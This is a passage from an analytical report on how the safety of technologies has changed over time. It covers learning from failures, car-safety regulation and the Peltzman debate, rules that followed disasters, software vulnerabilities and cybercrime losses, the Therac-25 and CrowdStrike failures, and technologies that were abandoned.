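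They tested the method on American liver transplants. The usual regression showed strong learning from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. They then checked whether a hospital's results improved over its next ten operations after a patient died within a day of surgery. Results did not improve, and the chance of such a death in the next operation was 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1.2%. This test could miss slower learning, since an average hospital performs ten operations in only about three months, and a new procedure or training course may take longer.

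So the evidence that accident rates fell across whole industries is much stronger than the evidence that learning from failures, rather than practice or new equipment, caused the fall.

### How long lessons last

Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, launch organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, half the knowledge from failures would be gone after about six years, and half the knowledge from successes after about eight months. The estimates come from the same kind of regression, so the same doubts apply. Haunschild and Sullivan found that their model fitted best when it gave full weight to events from the previous year, two-thirds weight to those from the year before that, one-third to those a year older, and none to earlier ones.

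The Space Review describes a lesson that the launch industry forgot. After damaged wiring caused a failure, special teams inspected the wiring of existing boosters and engineers developed new tools and procedures to protect it, but damaged wiring caused another failure twelve years later.

Forgetting can stop the accident rate from falling below some level, even if the technology itself sets no such limit. If an organisation keeps 89% of its experience each year and use stays constant, its stock of experience levels off at about nine years' worth. If it keeps 34%, the stock levels off at one and a half years' worth. An accident rate that follows a power law in that stock then levels off too. But if use keeps growing at rate g, the stock eventually grows at g as well, so accidents still increase at (1 − b)g, though from a higher level than without forgetting.

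### Starting dates, floors and redesigns

The learning exponent, b, depends on when we start counting experience. Counting American miles from 1921 instead of 1900 lowers b from 0.49 to 0.37, with the death rates unchanged. The early miles are few, but they make up most of the experience at the start of the fit. Calendar models depend on the starting date in a different way. Wheatley and colleagues got similar estimates of the 2014 reactor accident rate from every starting year between 1970 and 1985. When they started later, the estimate rose and the decline was no longer significant.

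Floors are hard to recognise in advance. The American road death rate fell by another two-thirds between the setback of the 1960s and 1995, although a forecaster could reasonably have concluded after the setback that it had reached its minimum. Duffey and Saull derive their floor of one per 200,000 hours partly from fatal airline accidents, but by 2000 US airlines had only about one fatal accident per 5 million flying hours, a rate some 25 times lower. The floor is also based on near misses and paperwork errors, so it may describe human error in general, but in that case it can't be used to forecast deaths.

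Their evidence for the starting rate is even weaker. They plot each airline's fatal accident rate against its total flying hours, find that the points lie along a straight line on logarithmic scales, and call this a "remarkable constancy of risk". But the rate is the number of accidents divided by those same hours, so airlines with one accident each would fall on exactly that line even if some were far more dangerous than others.

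Redesign is a problem for all four models, because experience with the old version may not apply to the new one. Duffey and Saull expect the past to predict the future only if there are no "dramatic technology shifts". Engineers fit Crow-AMSAA separately within each test phase, according to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) says that an estimate made at the end of testing can understate the final product's reliability, because it generally leaves out later design improvements.

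The formulas give some idea of how many accidents a redesign could add. Suppose use doubles every year, b is 0.5, and a new version replaces the old one each January. If all experience carries over, accidents rise by 41% a year. They rise at the same rate if every version starts from nothing, because each version gets twice as much use as the last, but there are about 2.4 times as many accidents in any given year. When use is constant, the difference keeps growing, because a technology that keeps its experience goes on getting safer while one that starts afresh each year has the same number of accidents every year. Most redesigns probably fall between these extremes, as the Delta rocket did when its designers replaced the parts that had failed on Thor.

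## Was it regulation that made technologies safer, and did it take disasters?

Regulation made several technologies safer, but its share of the improvement is hard to measure because engineers were also improving their designs, courts and insurers were making accidents more expensive, and richer customers could pay for safer products. Many accident rates were already falling before the rules came. The American road death rate, for example, fell about as fast in the four decades before 1960, when there were no federal car-safety standards, as it did in the decades after. The standards may still have mattered, since progress might have slowed without them.

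American cars provide the best test, because the government has detailed crash records and has evaluated most safety equipment. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, calculated for NHTSA, the road-safety agency, that deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles, including greater use of seat belts, alone would have cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level, and everything else alone would have cut it to 43%. Together they cut it to 19% (0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19).

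By 1983 safer vehicles had cut the risk by only 13%, while all other changes had cut it by 49%. These included new motorways, more women driving, and baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous driving years. After 1983 most of the improvement came from vehicles and seat belts.

### Did drivers cancel out the benefit?

In the late 1960s the federal government required cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. A few years later the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes this as the result he was most confident about.

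Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks. According to Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, Lave and Weber had set out the basic idea in 1970. It starts from

deaths = crashes × chance of death in a crash.

If new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, a 25% increase in crashes cancels the benefit. Pedestrians are worse off, because they face more dangerous driving and a padded instrument panel doesn't protect them. Peltzman reported this pattern, with fewer deaths inside cars and more outside them.

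Peltzman used figures from before the safety standards to estimate how the death rate depended on factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers. He then projected the rate to 1972 and found that the actual rate was no lower. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other studies that had found large reductions in occupant deaths. National totals also mix cars that met the standards with older ones that did not. Motorcycling boomed in those years too, which would have raised deaths outside cars however car drivers behaved.

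Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, instead compared 236,000 individual vehicles that were in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. But every car built before 1968 was at least seven years old when the study period began. Robertson controlled for age, but with only four years of crashes it is hard to separate the effect of the standards from the effects of newer cars and the people who drive them. He estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths. If that covers only the four years he studied, it is more than two and a half times NHTSA's later estimate for all safety equipment in those years.

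The dispute was still going on in 1984, when Graham and Garber noted in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that many researchers believed the standards had saved no lives.

NHTSA's later figures suggest that Peltzman's result has a simpler explanation than reckless driving: the federal standards were not yet saving many lives. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, estimate that safety equipment saved about 2,200 lives in 1972, and attribute only 601 of them to the standards, equal to about 1% of the year's 55,600 road deaths. Nobody could have found so small an effect in a death rate that had risen by 12% between 1961 and 1966. Engineering studies in Peltzman's time had implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the new devices. He was probably right to reject that figure, but the effect could be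 smaller without drivers becoming more reckless, because many old cars were still on the road and most people didn't wear their seat belts.

Cohen and Einav later found no significant evidence that seat belts make people drive more carelessly. Their 2003 paper, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as their belt laws and belt use changed, and found that greater belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA assumed. Antilock brakes may be a better example of Peltzman's effect. NHTSA found that the brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Drivers who trust their brakes may go faster, though there are other possible explanations.

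### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

Kahane's model estimates lives saved by working backwards from recorded deaths. Suppose 381 drivers wearing belts die in head-on crashes, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Earlier evaluations found that air bags cut the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3%, so 510 drivers would have died without them. Belts cut the risk by 42%, so 879 would have died without air bags or belts. The steering columns cut it by 12.1%, so 1,000 would have died without any of the three technologies. Together they therefore saved 619 lives. The model repeats this calculation for each year's recorded deaths.

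Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012:

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 15,485 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 2,407 |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 2,930 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 1,127 |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 1,350 |
| Side-impact protection, including side air bags | 32,288 | 1,512 |
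| Better brakes | 18,350 | 482 |
| Child seats | 9,891 | 357 |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | 1,362 |
| Five other technologies | 17,630 | 606 |

Seat belts account for more than half of the total, but they saved few lives until people wore them. The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, but the rule achieved much less than it could have because no state made people wear them. New York became the first to do so in 1984, according to ABC 17 News, and other states followed. Lives saved by all vehicle technologies then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988.

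The estimates assume that people would have driven the same way without the equipment, an assumption Peltzman disputed. Many of the evaluations compare people in the same crash, such as a belted driver and an unbelted passenger. This is a good way to measure how well a belt protects someone in a crash, but it can't show whether belted drivers crash more often. Kahane also acknowledges that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same lives.

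Regulation also accounts for only some of the lives saved by safety equipment. Simons and his co-authors estimate that the equipment saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019, and they attribute 552,174 of these, or 64%, to federal standards. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.

The 64% is based on the share of new cars that already had a technology just before NHTSA proposed a rule. If 30% had it then and all cars had it two years later, the method counts 30% as voluntary and 70% as the result of the rule, for every later year. This assumes that the technology would not have spread further without the rule. Customers might well have come to demand air bags anyway, in which case the rule deserves less credit. But the method also counts as voluntary some equipment that manufacturers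 fitted because of state laws, which required seat belts before the federal government did.

The equipment cost about $1.05 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the extra fuel needed to carry its weight. That is roughly $1.2 million for each life saved, not counting the injuries it prevented.

Estimates of lives saved depend heavily on how many people they assume would have died without safety measures. *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* (Jensen, 2018) describes a study by Robertson that credits all traffic-safety measures combined with preventing 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015. About 2.1 million people actually died, so the study implies 7.9 million deaths without the measures. Americans drove roughly 104 trillion miles over that period, which works out to about 7.6 deaths per 100 million miles. The actual rate in 1966, before the federal standards,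 was 5.5. Robertson's figure therefore assumes that driving would have become much more dangerous without the measures.

### Airline deregulation and random inspections

It is easier to separate the effect of regulation from other influences on safety when rules change suddenly or inspectors choose whom to inspect at random.

In 1978 Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose 1987) found no decline in safety afterwards and weak evidence of an improvement compared with the earlier trend, although critics had expected competition to make airlines cut corners on safety. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Rose extended the 1955–77 trend in accident rates to 1978–86 and found the actual rates close to it or slightly below. There were so few accidents a year that the study could have missed a moderate effect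 in either direction.

The Mackinac Center counts 6.2 fatal accidents a year in the 24 years before deregulation and 3.2 a year in the 24 years after. But the accident rate had already been falling for decades, so the number would probably have dropped without deregulation.

Deregulation left the government's safety rules in place. Rose's result therefore suggests that airlines can compete on price without becoming more dangerous while a safety regulator watches them, but it doesn't show what they would do without one. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* gives some reason for concern. It studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were smaller. Rose (1992) points out in *Fear of Flying* that deregulation can also change the risk of travel indirectly. Cheaper tickets make travel safer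 for people who would otherwise have driven, while some passengers move from jets to commuter airlines.

Workplace inspections are usually hard to evaluate because inspectors don't choose workplaces at random and often come after an accident or a complaint. If the workplace had just had an unlucky year, its injuries would have fallen even without an inspection. If it was unusually dangerous, it may still look worse than uninspected workplaces. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can give highly inaccurate results for this reason.

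California's safety agency, however, selected some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

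This is the clearest evidence that enforcement makes work safer. The 9% is the effect of an extra inspection on firms that already had to follow the rules, so the rules as a whole may have a much larger effect. It also covers routine injuries, so it is weak evidence about explosions or other disasters.

### Insurers and inspection by the industry itself

Insurers, as well as governments, can impose safety rules. They can refuse to cover a dangerous boiler or charge more for it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began combining inspection with insurance in 1866, the year after the Sultana exploded. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) give two later examples in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and the Closed Claims Project used pooled malpractice claims to develop better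 medical practices, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, has crash-tested cars since 1995 to encourage designs that exceed federal standards.

Many of Trout's co-authors work in insurance, so they have an interest in its success. Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm they don't have to pay for. Trout and colleagues propose a similar system for AI agents, but they warn that the agents change so fast that records of past losses will soon be out of date.

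American nuclear utilities went further and agreed to inspect one another. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. INPO shows the grades to the heads of all the member companies, so a poor grade is embarrassing, and it can also raise the plant's insurance premium. The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

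American reactors averaged several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably helped, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and their effects are hard to separate. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty, and INPO's continuing criticism then helped force out senior executives.

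### Disasters and the rules that followed

Several well-known safety rules came soon after disasters. The next table gives the time from each disaster to the main response, and the time from an earlier warning of a similar danger. For laws and treaties, the response date is the date of adoption.

| Disaster | Main response | Earlier warning | Years from disaster | Years from warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
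| Titanic, 1912 | First international convention on safety at sea, 1914 | The Norge sank in 1904 with lifeboats for under a third of those aboard | 2 | 10 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | US law requiring safety tests before a drug goes on sale, 1938 | Officials asked Congress to replace the weak 1906 drug law in 1933 | under 1 | 5 |
| Grand Canyon air collision, 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | A collision near Washington killed 55 people in 1949 | 2 | 9 |
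| Thalidomide, withdrawn 1961 | US law requiring proof that drugs work, 1962 | A doctor reported nerve damage in 1960 | 1 | 2 |
| Flixborough, 1974 | European directive on major chemical hazards, 1982 | Escaping gas caught fire at Feyzin in France and killed 18 people in 1966 | 8 | 16 |
| Seveso, 1976 | The same directive, 1982 | The same reaction killed a man at Bolsover in 1968 | 6 | 14 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, 1979 | A similar valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977 | under 1 | 2 |
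| Bhopal, 1984 | US law on chemical emergencies and the public's right to know, 1986 | A gas leak killed a worker at the plant in 1981 | 2 | 5 |

The median lag is about two years from the disaster but seven years from the warning. The second figure is less reliable because warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight, and someone else might choose an earlier one.

A law's date can also make the response to a disaster look faster than it was. The First World War kept the 1914 convention from taking effect as planned. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not issue its main rule on preventing chemical accidents until 1996, almost twelve years after Bhopal.

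Disasters often helped to pass laws that people had already proposed. The drug bill had been stuck in Congress for four years when Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent and not tested for safety, killed about 100 people. The Grand Canyon accident alone may not have been enough to get the Federal Aviation Act passed, since the Act came after two more mid-air collisions in the spring of 1958.

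After thalidomide, a sedative, was found to cause severe birth defects when taken during pregnancy, countries changed their drug laws at very different speeds. The United States changed its law within a year, although it had suffered least of the three countries compared here. Britain passed a licensing law in 1968, and West Germany did not require full approval of new drugs until a law of 1976. About 10,000 babies were born with defects worldwide, but only about 17 known cases were in the United States, where a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used a 1938 law to keep the drug off the market. This is good evidence that the 1938 law worked, although it also took a sceptical official to apply it.

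The 1962 law was a poor match for the thalidomide disaster, which helped it pass. Thalidomide was an effective but unsafe sedative, whereas the law's main addition was a requirement to prove that drugs were effective. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* describes Peltzman's 1973 argument that the resulting delays to new drugs did far more harm than the law did good. A rule can make a technology safer and still do harm by keeping useful products from people who need them.

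### Disasters without rules, and rules without disasters

The table lists only disasters that led to a response, so it can't show how often disasters lead to one. Some much larger disasters changed little. In 1987 the Philippine ferry Doña Paz collided with a tanker and more than 4,000 people died, probably more than twice the Titanic's toll. The convention adopted in response to the Titanic's sinking covers only international voyages, and governments have never adopted a comparable binding treaty for domestic ferries. The Soviet Union kept the Kyshtym nuclear accident of 1957 secret for decades, so there was no public pressure for new rules.

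Ammonium nitrate explosions destroyed much of Oppau in 1921 and killed nearly 600 people in the harbour at Texas City in 1947. After another explosion killed 15 people at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, in 2013, the Environmental Protection Agency revised its accident-prevention rules three times by 2024 but did not add ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals they cover.

Lessons learned in one country also don't always carry over to others. The solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide has poisoned patients again in countries with weaker controls, including about 70 children in the Gambia in 2022.

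Other rules came without a disaster. In 1973 scientists first put genes from one organism into bacteria that could copy them, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In 1974 a group under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments, and most did. About 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to resume the work safely. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that banned some experiments. The rules also required stronger physical barriers for riskier work, along with weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

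No known epidemic or illness has come from this research. But the controls may have had little to prevent. Tests suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared, and the Institutes began relaxing the controls within a few years. The case shows that researchers and officials can act before anyone is hurt, but not how many accidents they prevented. The technology was also unusually easy to control, because relatively few laboratories could do the work and many depended on federal grants that they could lose for breaking the rules.

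Commercial interests can favour early rules too. Aircraft makers and airlines lobbied for the first American aviation safety law, passed in 1926, because they thought the public wouldn't fly without it. Congress required licences for private nuclear reactors in 1954, before any commercial plant was running. The car-safety law of 1966 followed Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* rather than any one disaster, though about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. A disaster can get a safety rule passed, often quickly, but governments have also acted on expert warnings, industry lobbying and a steady toll of ordinary accidents.

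### How much of the improvement came from rules?

NHTSA's figures show that 21,696 people died in American cars and light trucks in 2012, and Simons and his co-authors credit the federal standards with saving 19,081 lives that year. Without the standards, roughly 40,800 people would have died, nearly twice as many. The death rate per mile would still have fallen since 1960, but by roughly 64% instead of 81%.

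The true effect could be smaller, because manufacturers would probably have adopted some of the equipment anyway and because Cohen and Einav found that seat belts save fewer lives than NHTSA assumes. But this calculation covers only federal vehicle standards. Governments also built safer roads and passed drunk-driving laws, so their total contribution was probably larger than that of the standards alone.

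The effects of safety regulation vary too much to apply a single percentage to other technologies. The steamboat law of 1852 was associated with 65% fewer explosions per person-mile, but much of that improvement would probably have happened without it. A single random inspection cut injuries by 9%. Car safety standards reduced deaths by about 1% in 1972 and by almost half in 2012, because new cars had replaced old ones and more people wore seat belts. An evaluation a few years after a law is passed can therefore badly underestimate its eventual effect.

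Forecasting a new technology's safety from an older technology's learning curve assumes that similar rules will follow. The death rate for people in American cars and light trucks halved about every 22 years between 1960 and 2012. By NHTSA's estimates, each halving would have taken about 35 years without safety standards.

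## Which technologies did not become safer, or were given up?

Reported harm involving software has grown for decades, though it is unclear whether each dollar or hour spent online has become riskier. Software is the closest precedent for AI, because AI systems are software. They change often, attract attackers and run as many identical copies. Other technologies, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, never became safe enough to keep.

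### Published flaws and reported losses

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The public list CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each published flaw a number. The next table adds up the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The losses are those people reported to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

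| Year | Published vulnerabilities | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19,862 | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | 24,647 | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | 28,312 | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | 39,718 | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 47,801 | $20.9 billion |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,928 | not yet published |

Counts of vulnerabilities for 2025 differ slightly. The Stack gives 48,185, and Computer Weekly reports a count of 49,972 by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Forecasts have been off by much more. In June 2026 FIRST expected about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), but Epoch AI's count passed that number in September.

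Much of the increase early in 2026 came from changes in record-keeping. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the excess over the forecast up to April to two organisations that had greatly expanded their work. The monthly CVE count tripled between April and October. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of this year's surge to people using AI to search for flaws, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

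The number of published software flaws can rise while the software gets safer, because a flaw is published only after somebody has found it, and often after the maker has fixed it. Google found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

The number of flaws that attackers use is a better sign of danger, but the sources disagree about whether it has risen. Business Standard found no increase in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws by July 2026. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is 67% more per month (Greig, *Google*, 2026). VulnCheck says attackers exploit a stable 1.4% of flaws (Clubic, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). Since the number of recorded flaws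 has doubled, a stable share means the number exploited has doubled too, so there has probably been a real increase.

### Fraud and ransomware

Losses reported to the FBI grew from $17.8 million in 2001 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Complaints rose from 49,711 to just over a million, so the average loss per complaint went from about $360 to $20,699.

The FBI attributes 85% of the 2025 losses to fraud, in which criminals persuaded people to make fake investments or pay false invoices. The software involved often worked as its makers intended. The five crime types the FBI groups as cyber threats (data breaches, ransomware, malware, SIM swaps and botnets) account for only $518 million, or 2.5%. That is down from $666 million in 2023, but losses from personal data breaches, which the FBI lists separately, rose from $744 million to $1.3 billion over the same period.

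Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Payments fell 8% in 2025 to about $820 million, while the number of attacks criminals claimed rose about 50%, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*, which cites the analysis firm Chainalysis. Payments per claimed attack therefore fell almost 40%. Victims paid only 28% of ransoms, a record low according to TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*. But Bashir (2026) reports that the median payment rose 368%. Gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so the number of claimed attacks can rise just because more victims refuse.

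### Has going online become more dangerous?

To compare these losses with those of other technologies, we need a measure of exposure. One possible measure is American online retail sales, which the US Census Bureau puts at roughly $35 billion in 2001, $800 billion in 2020 and $1.2 trillion in 2024. Losses reported to the FBI were therefore about 5 cents per $100 of sales in 2001, 50 cents in 2020 and $1.40 in 2024.

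Shopping is a poor match for investment fraud, which causes the largest losses, and few people had heard of the complaint centre in 2001. The rise since 2020 is harder to dismiss. Losses grew fivefold in five years, while American prices rose by about a quarter and the number of Americans online hardly changed. Complaints rose by only 27%, so more frequent reporting alone does not explain the increase. Reported losses per American internet user have therefore roughly quadrupled after inflation.

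Other measures look better. Anderson and colleagues' *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value since their 2012 study but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Jardine's *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015) divided figures for flaws, attacks and costs by the size of the internet and found that most of the rates looked better than the raw numbers. Ransomware payments per connected device have also fallen, because payments dropped while the number of devices grew.

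Fraud against Americans has probably become worse per person, but there is no good evidence that software has become more dangerous per device. There is also no sign of the steady fall in harm seen with cars and aircraft.

### Why software learning stalls

When a company repairs one weakness, attackers look for another, whereas strengthening an aircraft wing where it cracked doesn't make it crack elsewhere. The repair can even help attackers. Greig reports that hackers increasingly use AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which can reveal a flaw that remains on every computer without the patch. According to Clubic, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

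Programmers also keep replacing code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reported that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Software does get safer with age, but mainly in code that programmers leave alone. Suppose a company introduces 100 flaws a year with its new code and removes a fifth of all existing flaws each year. The total settles at 500, where removals equal additions. If the company starts writing twice as much code, the total climbs to 1,000, even though it still removes a fifth of the flaws each year.

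New software often repeats well-known mistakes. More than 8,000 of the flaws published in 2025 were cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. According to The Stack, programmers have known about this problem for decades and can easily avoid it. Attackers also still exploit flaws that owners have left unpatched for years, according to *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA).

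The same flaw can exist in thousands or millions of copies of a program. According to Clubic, attackers sabotaged the refrigerators of about 700 French supermarkets, and investigators found one make of refrigeration controller among the equipment the attackers had broken into. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in a controller of that make, and within 1 hour 40 minutes it saw the first attempt to exploit one of them. The maker had already stopped issuing patches for that controller.

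Software makers rarely pay for the harm that flaws in their products cause, because their licences usually exclude or cap liability. American railways became safer for their workers after new laws made each death much more expensive for the employer, but most software companies have not yet faced a similar change. An EU directive adopted in 2024 extends product liability to software sold from 9 December 2026, but it covers harm to individuals, not a business's lost revenue.

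Finally, victims often keep attacks quiet, so other companies can't learn from them. An unknown number never report the crime, according to CyberScoop. The FBI recorded only $32 million of ransomware losses in 2025, about 4% of the payments Chainalysis traced. Chainalysis covers the whole world, which explains part of the gap, but the FBI also calls its own figure artificially low. The figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims report an attack without giving any loss.

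### The Therac-25

Software can also kill without an attacker. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with X-rays or with a much weaker beam of electrons. To make X-rays, it fired a powerful electron beam at a metal target. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, so it moved the target out of the way but left the beam at full power. The patient received perhaps a hundred times the intended dose. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient at the clinic.

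Some of the Therac-25's code came from an older model, the Therac-20, which had the same fault. The Therac-20 had separate hardware that shut off the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. The software's good record had depended on that hardware, but the Therac-25's designers removed much of it and relied on the software instead.

The manufacturer also misdiagnosed an early accident. After an overdose in July 1985, it suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed before the manufacturer added independent hardware protection that could stop the beam whatever the software did.

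### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update referred to a 21st item of data, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. The program tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to access, which crashed Windows. Earlier updates of the same kind had worked because none of them needed the missing item.

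CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start up to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

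This was a common-cause failure. If the same 8.5 million computers had each crashed once on a random day of the year, about 23,000 would have failed each day and few people would have noticed. The yearly accident rate per computer would have been the same, but the harm would have been far smaller.

The outage is also an example of limited liability. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses it put at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had said the contract capped any payment at less than $10 million, under 2% of the claim.

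### Where software became safer

Some kinds of software flaw have become much rarer. Many serious flaws let a program read or write outside the memory assigned to it, and memory-safe programming languages prevent most such errors. Google began writing more of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old code alone. According to Vander Stoep and Rebert, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and from more than 200 a year to fewer than 50. Like interlocking on Victorian railways, memory-safe languages protect against human error.

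Automatic updates have also helped. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers, although Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier. Computers that install patches automatically are much less vulnerable to such an attack. But the CrowdStrike update was also installed automatically, and a faulty update sent this way can break millions of computers in a day. Companies can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group of computers first, as CrowdStrike has done with this kind of update since the outage.

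### Technologies that people dropped or restricted

The next table lists five technologies that people gave up or restricted at least partly because of the harm they did.

| Technology | Recorded harm | Why people stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen airships | 48 deaths on the R101 (1930) and 36 in the Hindenburg fire (1937) | Fire risk, no helium for Germany, faster aeroplanes | Small helium airships still fly |
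| Thalidomide as a sedative | About 10,000 babies with birth defects | Danger in pregnancy | Doctors prescribe it for a complication of leprosy and a blood cancer, under strict controls |
| Leaded petrol | Deaths of refinery workers; damage to children's brains | Lead ruined catalytic converters; evidence of harm to health | The last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
| Asbestos | More than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide, by WHO's estimate | Cancer and lung disease, compensation claims | Many countries ban it, but some still use it |
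| Gene therapy | One death in a 1999 trial; leukaemia in 5 of 20 children in two others | Regulators halted trials | Regulators have approved treatments since 2012 |

Hydrogen was only part of the reason airships disappeared. Before the Hindenburg, German passenger airships had carried tens of thousands of people without killing a passenger. The deadliest airship accident, the 1933 crash of the US Navy's Akron, killed 73 people even though the ship was filled with helium, which does not burn. Germany could not switch to helium because the United States would not sell it any. By 1939 aeroplanes carried passengers across the Atlantic much faster, so an airship operator that survived the Hindenburg disaster would still have lost most of its customers.

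Accidents caused little of the harm from leaded petrol and asbestos. Five workers died at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, soon after leaded petrol went on sale, but exhaust from normally working engines did more harm. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in. British deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, rose from 153 in 1968 to about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, although asbestos imports had peaked by the 1970s and Britain completed its ban in 1999. Dividing each year's deaths by that year's exposure would have greatly understated the risk when asbestos use was highest and greatly overstated it after people stopped using it.

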